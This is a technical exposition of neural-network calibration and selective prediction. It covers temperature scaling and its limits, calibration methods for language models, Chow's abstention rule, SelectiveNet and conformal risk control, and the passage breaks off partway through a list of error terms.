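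An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. If two networks give "cat" a probability of 99% and a third gives it 1%, the average is 66%. Averaging lowers confidence only on inputs where the networks disagree, which label smoothing can't do, but it doesn't help when they all make the same mistake.

These techniques limit the network's confidence without showing it its mistakes on new data. Someone has to choose how much to limit it, and using held-out labels to make that choice adds another signal of correctness.

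### Warming up on random noise

Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, trace overconfidence to the beginning of training, not to the end, as described so far. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026 as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*. KAIST, the South Korean research university where they work, issued a press release that month, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, which describes random initialisation, the usual practice of starting a network with random weights, as a possible fundamental cause of overconfidence.

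A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its softmax often strongly favours one class. Cheon and Paik correct this with a short warm-up, in which they train the network on images of random noise, each with a label drawn at random from the ten classes. They draw new noise and labels at every step. Then they train on CIFAR-10 photographs as usual.

During the warm-up, each class is the label one time in ten whatever the input, so the average slope of the log-loss for class $k$ is $p_k - 0.1$, and training pushes every probability towards 0.1. The preprint reports that confidence on real photographs also fell towards this chance level, although the network had not yet seen any, and that the same happened on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy stayed at chance too, so confidence and accuracy agreed.

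This part of the effect needs no real labels, and it does count as calibration. But the network's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, just as with the forecaster who always says 0.74. And for a network that is just guessing, a tenth is the right confidence only if the ten real classes are about equally common. If half the photographs showed cats, a network that guessed cat every time would be right half the time.

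Everything beyond chance level came from the real labels. Cheon and Paik trained simple layered networks, two to six layers deep, on 500 to 32,000 photographs. Warm-up lowered the ECE at every combination of depth and dataset size, most of all for deep networks with little data. In the main comparison, they trained ten networks with warm-up and ten without. Average confidence clearly exceeded accuracy in the networks without warm-up. In the warmed-up networks, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero ($P = 0.432$), though with ten networks a small gap could easily have gone undetected. The benefit remained when they compared networks at equal accuracy, so it can't be explained only by the warmed-up networks learning more. After training, the warmed-up networks were also less confident on the house numbers, which belong to none of their ten classes.

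The experiments make a good case that the starting point matters for small networks with few examples. Cheon and Paik overstate this when they call random initialisation the underlying cause of miscalibration. Even after noise warm-up, larger logits keep lowering the loss on a memorised training set. The vision transformer that Carrell and colleagues tracked had no warm-up, yet its ECE was below 0.05 early in training, and it became overconfident only as it began to memorise its 10,000 training images.

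## How does temperature scaling work, and what can it not repair?

Once a network has memorised its training set, larger logits keep lowering the loss, and its confidence on new inputs climbs above its accuracy. Temperature scaling shrinks the logits again after training. It divides all of them by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

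At a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, an input with logits 3, 1 and 0 has probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Very high temperatures push all three probabilities towards one third, and temperatures near zero push the largest towards 1. The class with the largest logit has the highest probability at every positive temperature, so predictions and accuracy don't change.

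*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 used the same multiplier to test forecasts of yes-or-no events. Guo and colleagues applied it to modern networks in 2017.

### Fitting the temperature

The engineer freezes the network's weights, runs labelled held-out examples through the network, and stores the logits. The engineer then finds the value of $T$ that gives the lowest average log loss on those examples. Guo and colleagues report that a standard optimiser does this in about ten steps, which take a fraction of a second.

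The temperature is fitted with the same loss that made the network overconfident, but on held-out examples, some of which the network gets wrong. These mistakes generally push the temperature up. Fitting the temperature on the memorised training set would make the overconfidence worse.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that a single misclassified example in the held-out set is enough to give the loss a unique minimum. If there are none, the best temperature is zero, which is a danger when the held-out set is small. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as one safeguard, but this would also prevent temperature scaling from correcting an underconfident network such as ConvNeXt, whose logits need to be enlarged.

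### The condition at the optimum

The derivation is easier with $\beta = 1/T$. For $n$ held-out examples, where $z_{ik}$ is the logit of class $k$ on example $i$ and $y_i$ is the label, the average log loss is

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log \sum_k e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{i y_i}\Bigr]$$

Differentiating the first term gives $\sum_k p_{ik} z_{ik}$, where $p_{ik}$ is the rescaled probability of class $k$. This is the average logit the true class would have if the rescaled probabilities were correct. Differentiating the second term gives the logit that the true class actually has. The slope is zero when the two agree on average:

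$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{i y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k p_{ik}(T)\, z_{ik}$$

The second derivative of the loss is the average variance of the logits under the rescaled probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex and an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

Suppose a network gives the logits 3, 1 and 0, in some order, on each of a hundred held-out images. The true class has the logit 3 on 70 images, 1 on 20 and 0 on 10, so the accuracy is 0.70. The left side of the condition is then 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.3. The right side falls from 2.65 at a temperature of 1 to 2.12 at a temperature of 2, and equals 2.3 at about 1.56. At that temperature the top confidence is 0.70, which matches the accuracy.

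### What the labels contribute

The labels appear only on the left side of the condition, which is a single average over the held-out set. An engineer who has the logits needs only that average, 2.3, to fit the temperature, and doesn't need to know which images the network got wrong. Ordinary training, by contrast, gives the network a separate signal of correctness on every example.

The logits determine the right side at every temperature, but not which temperature is correct. In the example, the best temperature for the same logits is 1 if the true classes occur as often as the original probabilities imply, with about 84 predictions right. It is 2 if only about 63 are right and the errors follow the flatter probabilities, and zero if all are right.

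The network's own outputs can't replace the labels used to fit the temperature. If the engineer uses the network's predictions as labels, every prediction counts as correct and the temperature falls toward zero. If the engineer draws labels at random from the network's probabilities, the labels match those probabilities on average, so the best temperature is 1, which leaves the network unchanged. A method that sets the temperature without labels therefore needs some other source of information about errors.

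Labels that hide disagreement between annotators also distort the fitted temperature. In all nine of Dogah's model-dataset combinations, the temperature that best matched human vote shares was 1.26 to 3.48 times the one fitted to single labels. If the network favours the same class as the majority, majority-vote labels raise the average logit of the true class and make the fitted temperature too low. However, Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different examples, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

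### The 2017 comparison

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several other corrections, all fitted on held-out labels:

- **Histogram binning** groups predictions by confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its group.
- **Isotonic regression** also produces a staircase of corrected values, but it chooses the group boundaries itself and never gives a higher raw confidence a lower corrected one.
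- **Platt scaling**, from 1999, is for two classes. It multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another.
- **Vector scaling** extends this to many classes, with a separate multiplier and offset for each.
- **Matrix scaling** also lets every class's logit influence every other's.

These are some of the ECEs they measured, in per cent, with 15 bins. The last two rows are for text classifiers, one sorting news articles by topic and the other labelling film reviews as favourable or not.

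| Dataset and network | Before | Histogram | Isotonic | Vector | Matrix | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 1.26 |
| Birds (200 species), ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 4.34 | 5.22 | 3.00 | 21.13 | 1.85 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 4.36 | 4.77 | 2.23 | did not converge | 1.86 |
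| 20 News, averaging network | 8.02 | 3.60 | 5.52 | 4.61 | 9.10 | 4.11 |
| Film reviews, TreeLSTM | 6.63 | 1.93 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 |

In Guo and colleagues' full results, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in ten of fifteen image cases and in none of the four text cases. Their claim that it outperformed every other method on images is therefore a little generous, and many of the margins are small enough to depend on the choice of bins. But temperature scaling was never far behind, and it was by far the simplest method.

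The other methods could also reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, histogram binning raised the ResNet's error rate from 22% to 48%, because it corrects each class separately, which can change the top-ranked class. Matrix scaling raised the error rate on CIFAR-100 from 28% to 39%.

### Why one number was often enough

Matrix scaling can make every adjustment that temperature scaling can, so it performs worse only because it overfits. With a hundred classes, it has 10,100 parameters, which Guo and colleagues fitted on 5,000 held-out images. Temperature scaling is hard to overfit because it has only one parameter.

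Vector scaling had 200 adjustable parameters on CIFAR-100, but the fitted multipliers were nearly the same for every class, so the result was roughly temperature scaling. We would expect this if the main fault is the one described earlier, in which training enlarges all the logits together once a network has memorised its training data, because dividing by a constant reverses that enlargement. Guo and colleagues also found that the best temperature kept rising as training went on and the network's predictions became more certain.

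Another advantage of temperature scaling is that it never changes a prediction. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other correction that multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds offsets has this property. For example, adding 0.1 to one class's logit changes the prediction whenever that class was less than 0.1 behind the top class.

*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) weakens the case for simple methods by showing that the ideal correction can be more complicated even in a very simple problem. Suppose there are two classes and the logit follows a bell curve within each. The ideal corrected logit is the logarithm of the ratio of the two curves, adjusted for how common each class is. If the curves are equally wide, this is a linear function of the original logit, which Platt scaling can represent. If one curve is wider, the function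 has a squared term, which neither Platt scaling nor temperature scaling can represent.

This method applies temperature scaling first and then fits a full matrix on top, with penalties that keep the extra parameters near zero unless there is enough held-out data to justify them. In 1,365 experiments on tabular data, using seven kinds of model and 65 datasets, unpenalised matrix scaling raised the log loss by 0.064 on average, while temperature scaling lowered it by 0.015 and the new method by 0.021. In a rank-based test, the new method beat all the others, while temperature scaling was statistically indistinguishable from leaving the model's outputs unchanged.

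For deep image networks, the penalised matrix had a much smaller advantage over temperature scaling. With a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the log loss by 0.602 and the matrix lowered it by 0.608. The exception was LeNet, a 1998 design, where the reductions were 0.134 and 0.273. So the matrix's extra parameters help most where inflated logits were not the main problem.

### Matching average confidence to accuracy

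*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) keeps the single temperature but chooses $T$ so that average confidence on the held-out set equals accuracy. As $T$ rises, average confidence falls steadily from 1 towards $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, so exactly one temperature fits as long as the network's accuracy is above $1/K$.

Expectation consistency needs only the number of correct predictions. This is even less label information than temperature scaling uses, because temperature scaling also needs the true class of each misclassified image. For 5,000 held-out images, the number correct is one of 5,001 possible counts, so this signal of correctness carries about 12 bits of information.

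Temperature scaling and expectation consistency can disagree. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a hundred images with logits 3, 1 and 0, the true class has the lowest logit in all 30 errors. The average logit of the true class drops to 2.1, temperature scaling picks a temperature of about 2.05, and the top confidence becomes 0.62, although accuracy is still 70%. Expectation consistency gives 0.70 because its result doesn't depend on which of the other classes is the true one. Temperature scaling makes the top class underconfident because a higher temperature gives more probability to the lowest-ranked class, which is the true class in every error.

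On real networks, temperature scaling and expectation consistency give almost the same calibration. Clarté and colleagues compared them on eight combinations of network and image dataset. Expectation consistency had an equal or slightly lower ECE in all eight, by at most half a percentage point. The two temperatures differed most for a VGG19 network on CIFAR-100, where temperature scaling gave 2.14 and expectation consistency gave 2.28. Temperature scaling reduced that network's ECE from 19.9% to 5.3%, and expectation consistency reduced it to 4.8%.

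They found larger differences in some artificial problems. When the true probabilities followed the smooth S-curve that logistic regression assumes, the two methods gave nearly the same results. When the true probabilities jumped from 0 to 0.5 to 1, as in the counterexample of Błasiok and colleagues, the temperatures could differ by about 30%, and expectation consistency gave better calibration. Clarté and colleagues consider expectation consistency the more principled method, but it guarantees only that two averages agree, which can happen while the network is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

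### Two groups, one temperature

If there are only two classes, no single temperature can calibrate the network that classified a hundred photographs in the first section. Its confidence was 0.9 on sixty photographs, of which it got 80% right, and 0.6 on the other forty, of which it got 65% right. Lowering 0.9 to 0.80 requires a temperature of 1.58, but raising 0.6 to 0.65 requires a temperature of 0.65.

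| | Temperature | Confidence on the sixty | Confidence on the forty | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.080 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.51 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.040 |
| Expectation consistency | 1.28 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.057 |
| Actual accuracy | | 0.80 | 0.65 | |

Temperature scaling halves the ECE by nearly correcting the larger group's calibration, but it makes the smaller group's calibration worse. Expectation consistency matches average confidence to overall accuracy exactly, but has a higher ECE than temperature scaling.

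With two classes, temperature scaling also can't bring the top confidence below 0.5, so if a network is right on only 30% of some group of inputs, its confidence on that group will stay too high.

Temperature scaling also adds no information about individual inputs. Two photographs with the same logits still get the same confidence as each other after scaling, even if one is easy to classify and the other is misleading. With two classes, scaling doesn't change the ranking of inputs by confidence, so the discrimination part of the Brier score stays the same. With more classes, the ranking can shift slightly, and this affects the answers a model withholds when it is allowed to abstain.

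This suggests training for the best discrimination and fixing the calibration afterwards, as *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) proposes. The paper shows that, for a form of logistic regression, the best discrimination and the best calibration require different training settings. Guo and colleagues' ResNet could also keep the two points of accuracy it would have lost by stopping early, if temperature scaling then corrected its confidences.

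### A proof of failure when classes overlap

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, describe a case where even the best temperature does badly. Some classes overlap, so certain inputs are equally likely to belong to either of two classes and never belong to any other. The network has memorised its training examples. It gives each example's label a much larger logit than the other classes, which get roughly equal logits, and it behaves similarly on nearby inputs.

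Suppose wolves and huskies look identical in photographs. When a new photograph closely resembles a training photograph labelled "wolf", the network gives wolf a high probability, although half of such new photographs show huskies. It gives husky no more probability than teapot. Raising the temperature lowers the probability of wolf, but spreads the difference evenly over all the other classes.

With a thousand classes that all overlap in pairs like this, the best temperature gives wolf a probability of 0.5 and every other class, including husky, about 0.0005. The average log loss is 4.15, compared with 0.69 for the correct answer of half wolf and half husky, and 6.91 for a uniform guess. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the excess over the correct answer's loss grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of classes. The excess for a uniform guess grows at the same rate, so they call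 the rescaled network asymptotically no better than random. They also prove that a version of mixup, which trains on blends of several nearby examples, keeps the error bounded no matter how many classes there are.

The theorem concerns the whole list of probabilities. In the wolf example, the top confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, so a top-class ECE would not reveal any error.

Chidambaram and Ge's experiments are less convincing than their proof. In one, they trained networks to separate two clouds of random points. As they moved the clouds closer together, the ECE after temperature scaling rose from 0.04 to 0.47, and the log loss from 0.26 to 4.30. But with two classes, a very high temperature turns every probability into one half and gives a log loss of 0.69 on any data. A properly fitted temperature should do at least about that well, so a log loss of 4.30 almost certainly means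 the search for the temperature failed. Chidambaram and Ge followed Guo and colleagues' implementation, in which Berta and colleagues later found a convergence bug, since fixed. The same objection applies to most of Chidambaram and Ge's results on photographs with deliberately corrupted labels.

### A temperature for each input

If a single temperature is too blunt, it can be made to vary by input. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, add a small network that uses the frozen classifier's internal features to estimate how typical they are of each class, and outputs a temperature for that input. They train it with log loss on held-out labels. The loss pushes the temperature down when the classifier was right and generally up when it was wrong, so the small network learns to give high temperatures to inputs that resemble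 past mistakes.

The results were better than with one temperature, though not always by much:

| Dataset and network | ECE before | One temperature | Temperature per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 2.15% | 0.93% | 0.76% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 5.76% | 3.76% | 2.95% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8.92% | 7.64% | 4.51% |

Joy and colleagues explain that the classifier can't learn these temperatures during its own training because by the end it gets nearly every training example right, which leaves almost nothing to push any temperature up. The small network has to be trained on data that includes the classifier's mistakes and the inputs they occurred on. It learns to predict error, which it expresses as a temperature, so it needs a signal of correctness for each held-out example rather than one average.

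### Language models

Temperature scaling works on a language model when the possible answers form a list. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of altered French inputs, averages the log probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each candidate answer and uses these averages as logits. The benchmark fits one temperature on unaltered inputs, then tests it on altered inputs alongside temperatures fitted for the alterations.

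*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model was badly miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. A single temperature of 2.5, used for every task, largely fixed this on several of them. The paper warned that more intensive training might damage calibration in ways that a temperature couldn't fix.

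According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a temperature fitted on one dataset generalises poorly to others. This matters more for a language model than for an image classifier, because people use the same language model for thousands of different tasks. The paper proposes adjusting the model and a set of class-specific temperatures together, so that the model becomes easier to correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses an auxiliary network to infer a temperature for each task.

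In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a temperature for each token, using a predictor fitted to example answers. They report 10 to 50% better calibration than earlier methods on three benchmarks.

*Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) tested whether setting a temperature for each token works better than using one per task. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them, which saves time when the two agree. The temperatures are meant to match the small model's probabilities to the larger model's, so no signal of correctness is involved. Choosing the ideal temperature for each token with hindsight brought a large improvement over one temperature per task, but networks trained to predict those temperatures did no better than the single temperature, and sometimes slightly worse.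 The hindsight gain shows only that better temperatures existed, and the model's internal state may not contain enough information to find them.

Choosing the temperature in hindsight doesn't always help enough either. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could produce random samples from a distribution specified in the prompt. For ten of twelve models, the original stayed further from the target than its fine-tuned versions, even with the best temperature chosen afterwards for each prompt. Temperature can only flatten or sharpen the distribution a model already has, so it couldn't correct the models' tendency to favour the wrong outputs.

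Raising the temperature is not guaranteed to flatten a language model's distribution over longer texts, because the model applies the temperature to one token at a time. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which a higher temperature can make the complete output less varied, since it can make the model more likely to choose a first token after which the second is almost certain.

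## When should a model decline to answer?

Declining to answer avoids mistakes but leaves the question for someone else to deal with. The usual way to weigh fewer mistakes against this extra work goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who studied character-reading machines in the 1950s.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs $d$. For a diagnosis network, $d$ might be the price of a doctor's time as a fraction of the harm done by a wrong diagnosis. If the prediction is right with probability $p$, answering costs $1-p$ on average. The network should answer when this is no more than $d$, which means when

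$$p \ge 1 - d$$

If the penalty for declining is a fraction $d$ of the penalty for an error, the network should answer whenever it is at least $1 - d$ likely to be right. For example, the threshold is 80% when $d$ is one fifth. With $K$ classes, the most probable class always has a probability of at least $1/K$, so the network should never decline once $d$ exceeds $1 - 1/K$.

The rule needs the probability that an answer is correct, but a network supplies only a confidence, which can differ from that probability. The network that classified a hundred photographs was right on 48 of the 60 it classified with confidence 0.9, and on 26 of the 40 it classified with confidence 0.6. If $d$ is 0.15, the threshold is 0.85, so the network answers the 60 and declines the 40. Its 12 errors give a loss of 12 and declining adds 6, for a total of 18, whereas declining all hundred would give 15. If $d$ is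 0.38, the threshold is 0.62, so the network again declines the 40, for a loss of 15.2, although answering them would give 14. Replacing 0.9 and 0.6 with the actual accuracies, 0.80 and 0.65, corrects both decisions.

Calibration alone doesn't guarantee good decisions, though. A forecaster that always gives a confidence of 0.74 is calibrated on these photographs. If $d$ is 0.25, it declines all of them for a total loss of 25, while the network answers the sixty and declines the forty for a total loss of 22. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, credit Chow with showing that the largest class probability is the best possible score for this decision if the classifier is calibrated. That holds if the probabilities are the true ones for each input. Top-class calibration is a weaker condition, and it makes Chow's rule the best only among rules that use the confidence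 alone.

The same comparison can be made partway through an answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that stops a language model's reasoning once the estimated chance of reaching a correct answer falls below a set reward for abstaining, which is $1-d$ in Chow's terms.

### Coverage and selective risk

$d$ is often hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of setting the penalty for a self-driving car handing control back to the driver. They instead fix a tolerable error rate and try to answer as many inputs as possible.

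A selective classifier is a pair of functions. One, $f$, predicts a class. The other, $g$, is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it declines, and usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. Coverage $\phi$ is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk $R$ is its error rate on those:

$$\phi = E[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

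The hundred photographs give two points on the curve. With a threshold of 0.9, the network answers 60 and gets 12 wrong, so coverage is 0.60 and selective risk is 0.20. With a threshold of 0.6, it answers all 100 and gets 26 wrong, so risk is 0.26. To reach 80% coverage, it would have to pick 20 of the 40 tied photographs at random, for an expected risk of 19/80, or about 0.24.

The area under the curve, or AURC, averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is 0.214 for the network and 0.26 for the constant forecaster, which can only discard photographs at random. A perfect ordering, with all 74 right predictions ahead of the 26 wrong ones, would give 0.037. AURC depends on accuracy as well as ordering, so another network that is right 99% of the time but orders its predictions at random would have an AURC of 0.01. Many researchers therefore subtract the area for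 a perfect ordering at the same accuracy, which leaves an excess of 0.177 for the first network.

Correcting the network's two confidences to 0.80 and 0.65 does not change the curve, because the curve depends only on the ranking, and the sixty photographs still rank above the forty.

### A threshold with a guarantee

An engineer could pick the lowest threshold at which the error rate on held-out examples meets the target. This tends to be too optimistic, because some thresholds look good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for that. The engineer supplies a trained network, any confidence score, $m$ labelled examples, a target risk $r^*$ and a small probability of failure $\delta$. The method then works as follows:

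1. Sort the examples by confidence and try the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the examples above the threshold, and compute an upper bound on the true error rate. The bound is the rate at which so few errors would occur with probability only $\delta/k$, where $k$ is the number of steps in the search, about $\log_2 m$.
3. If the bound is below $r^*$, try a lower threshold to answer more inputs. Otherwise try a higher one.
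4. Repeat, halving the range each time, and return the final threshold with its bound.

The bound can be well above the observed error rate. With 12 errors in 60 answers, the observed rate is 20%, but a single bound that holds with 95% probability is about 30%. Splitting $\delta$ over the $k$ steps is meant to leave less than a $\delta$ chance that any bound fails.

The proof sketch has a small gap because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, while the search chooses later thresholds using labels it has already used. A stricter correction would divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds the search could reach. This would make little practical difference. With 25,000 examples, $\delta = 0.001$ and a 2% target, the original correction needs at least 476 answered examples even if none are wrong, and the stricter one needs about 840.

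For ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv used roughly 25,000 labelled images to set thresholds and another 25,000 or so to test them. They set $\delta$ to 0.001 and used the largest softmax probability as the score. In the top-5 task, a prediction counts as right if the true class is among the network's five most probable. With a target risk of 2%, a ResNet-50 answered 59.35% of the test images and got 1.89% of those wrong. Under the ordinary top-1 rule, it answered only 26% at the same target. On CIFAR-10, another network answered 79% with a target of 1%. Every test risk they report was below its bound.

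This guarantee holds for any score, even one that is uncalibrated or isn't a probability. A poor ranking only means that the model answers fewer inputs or that the search can't reach the target. The method requires a signal of correctness, since it counts errors on held-out examples. It also assumes that later inputs come from the same source as those examples.

### Networks trained to reject

Thresholding discards some of the answers of a network trained to answer everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, argue that it may be better to train the network for the inputs it will answer. They compare two students preparing for an exam that has one question on each of ten topics and requires five answers. The student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than the one who studies all ten.

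SelectiveNet has three outputs on a shared body. One predicts the class, one produces a number between 0 and 1 that decides whether to answer, and one is an extra classifier used only in training. The loss for the first two is

$$\hat r + \lambda \max(0,\, c - \hat\phi)^2$$

where $\hat r$ is the average prediction loss on the training examples, weighted by the selection output, $\hat\phi$ is the average selection output, and $c$ is the target coverage. The network can lower $\hat r$ by giving little weight to examples it gets wrong, and the second term penalises it for rejecting too many. The extra classifier has to handle every example. Without it, the network would settle on a convenient subset before it had learned useful features.

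On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 2.43% at 90% coverage, compared with 2.89% for an ordinary network with a softmax threshold. At 70% coverage, the rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. Geifman and El-Yaniv call the second difference a 24% improvement, but it means about seven fewer mistakes on 7,000 answered images. SelectiveNet also needs a separately trained network for each target coverage.

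SelectiveNet's guarantee applies to coverage, the share of inputs it answers. When Geifman and El-Yaniv aimed for 75%, SelectiveNet answered 80% of test images. An ordinary network with a threshold set on its training images answered only 64%, presumably because it was more confident on images it had already learned. They correct these mismatches by setting the threshold on new, unlabelled images. With $n$ of these images, coverage falls within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the target with probability at least $1-\delta$. That margin is about two percentage points for 5,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$. The images don't need labels because coverage doesn't depend on which answers are right. To guarantee an error rate as well, an engineer has to run the 2017 threshold search.

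Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, add an "abstain" class to an ordinary classifier and change the loss. They treat prediction as a bet in which the network divides its money among the classes and may keep some back. A stake on the right class pays $o$ times its value, stakes on the others are lost, and the reserve keeps its value. Training maximises the average logarithm of the money left:

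$$\log\bigl(o\, p_y + p_{\text{abstain}}\bigr)$$

"Deep Gamblers" proves that the network should always abstain if the payoff $o$ for a correct prediction is below 1, and never abstain if $o$ is above the number of classes.

Suppose there are two classes and the more likely one has probability $p$. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best stake of $(op-1)/(o-1)$ when $p$ is above $1/o$, and the best stake is zero otherwise. With $o = 1.5$, the best stake is 0.7 of the network's money at $p = 0.9$ and nothing at $p = 0.6$. The break-even point $1/o$ corresponds to the threshold $1-d$ in Chow's rule.

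Above that point the reserve is a fixed function of $p$, so an ideal network would order inputs the same way by abstention score as by confidence. Any advantage must come from how the loss shapes the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that the main benefit is a better internal representation. In some experiments with SelectiveNet in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) follows earlier results by ignoring the selection output and thresholding the trained classifier's softmax confidence instead. Deep Gamblers does not guarantee an error rate, but its score can be used in the threshold search like any other.

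### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods use held-out examples to attach guarantees to the outputs of any model. Conformal risk control applies to a setting $\lambda$ that makes the model more cautious as it rises, such as a confidence threshold. For losses between 0 and 1, it chooses the lowest $\lambda$ at which

$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^n L_i(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on held-out example $i$ and $\alpha$ is the target. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the expected loss on a new example is then at most $\alpha$, provided that the examples are exchangeable (their order carries no information) and that raising $\lambda$ never increases the loss on any example. There is also a technical continuity condition.

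The proof starts with the case where $\lambda$ is set with the new example's loss included. The average loss over all $n+1$ examples is then at most $\alpha$. Each example is equally likely to be the new one, so the new example's expected loss is also at most $\alpha$. In practice the new loss is unknown, so the procedure uses the maximum possible loss, which is the 1 in the numerator. This can only make $\lambda$ higher, and a higher $\lambda$ can't increase the loss.

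That last step fails if more caution can increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) constructs losses for which the expected loss is arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two repairs. One replaces each example's loss at a given setting with its highest value at that setting or any more cautious one, which restores the guarantee but can make the model decline far more than necessary. The other adjusts only the average loss, and its guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that monotone losses make the procedure stable and that stability is enough to control risk, so other stable procedures can have guarantees too.

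This matters for abstention because selective risk, the error rate among answered inputs, isn't monotone in the threshold. If a model's most confident answer is wrong and its next two are right, raising the threshold to keep only the first answer lifts the error rate from one third to 100%. A loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or a refusal is monotone, but its average is the share of all inputs, including declined ones, that get a wrong answer. On the hundred photographs with $\alpha = 0.15$, a threshold of 0.9 passes, since 13/101 is about 0.13, and a threshold of 0.6 fails. At 0.9 the network answers sixty photographs and gets 20% of them wrong, so a user who took 15% to be the error rate among answers would be misled.

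| Method | What it controls | Form of the guarantee | Labels needed to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold search (2017) | Error rate on answered inputs | With probability at least $1-\delta$ | Yes |
| SelectiveNet with an adjusted threshold | Coverage | With probability at least $1-\delta$ | No |
| Conformal risk control | Share of all inputs answered wrongly | On average | Yes |

A guarantee on average still allows a high error rate for some held-out samples. An expected loss of 5% could mean that nine engineers out of ten see no errors, while the tenth, who drew an unlucky held-out sample, sees an error rate of 50%.

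None of these guarantees covers subgroups. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a single threshold for language models answering multiple-choice questions, then changed the mix of question groups. Risk exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. (They call the single-threshold method conformal risk control, but it uses the same binomial bound as Geifman and El-Yaniv's search.) Separate thresholds for nested groups of questions eliminated these failures on one benchmark for two of three models, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, the same two models either declined every question or still exceeded the limit in some group.

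### The gap to a perfect ordering

A guarantee limits errors but doesn't measure how many inputs a model declined unnecessarily. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures this by comparing the model with an oracle that answers all the inputs the model gets right before any it gets wrong. If the model's accuracy on all inputs is $a$, the oracle's accuracy at coverage $c$ is 1 when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ when $c > a$. The selective-classification gap $\Delta(c)$ is the oracle's accuracy minus the model's. On the hundred photographs at 60% coverage, the oracle scores 100% and the network 80%, so the gap is 0.20.

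They bound the gap by five terms:

$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

- $\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$ is noise, the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the answered inputs.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is how much more often this model is wrong on them than the best possible classifier.
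- $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$ is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong inputs. It compares the model's average chance of being right on the most promising share $c$ of inputs with its average chance on those it actually answers.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ comes from measuring on a finite test set and shrinks with the square root of its size.
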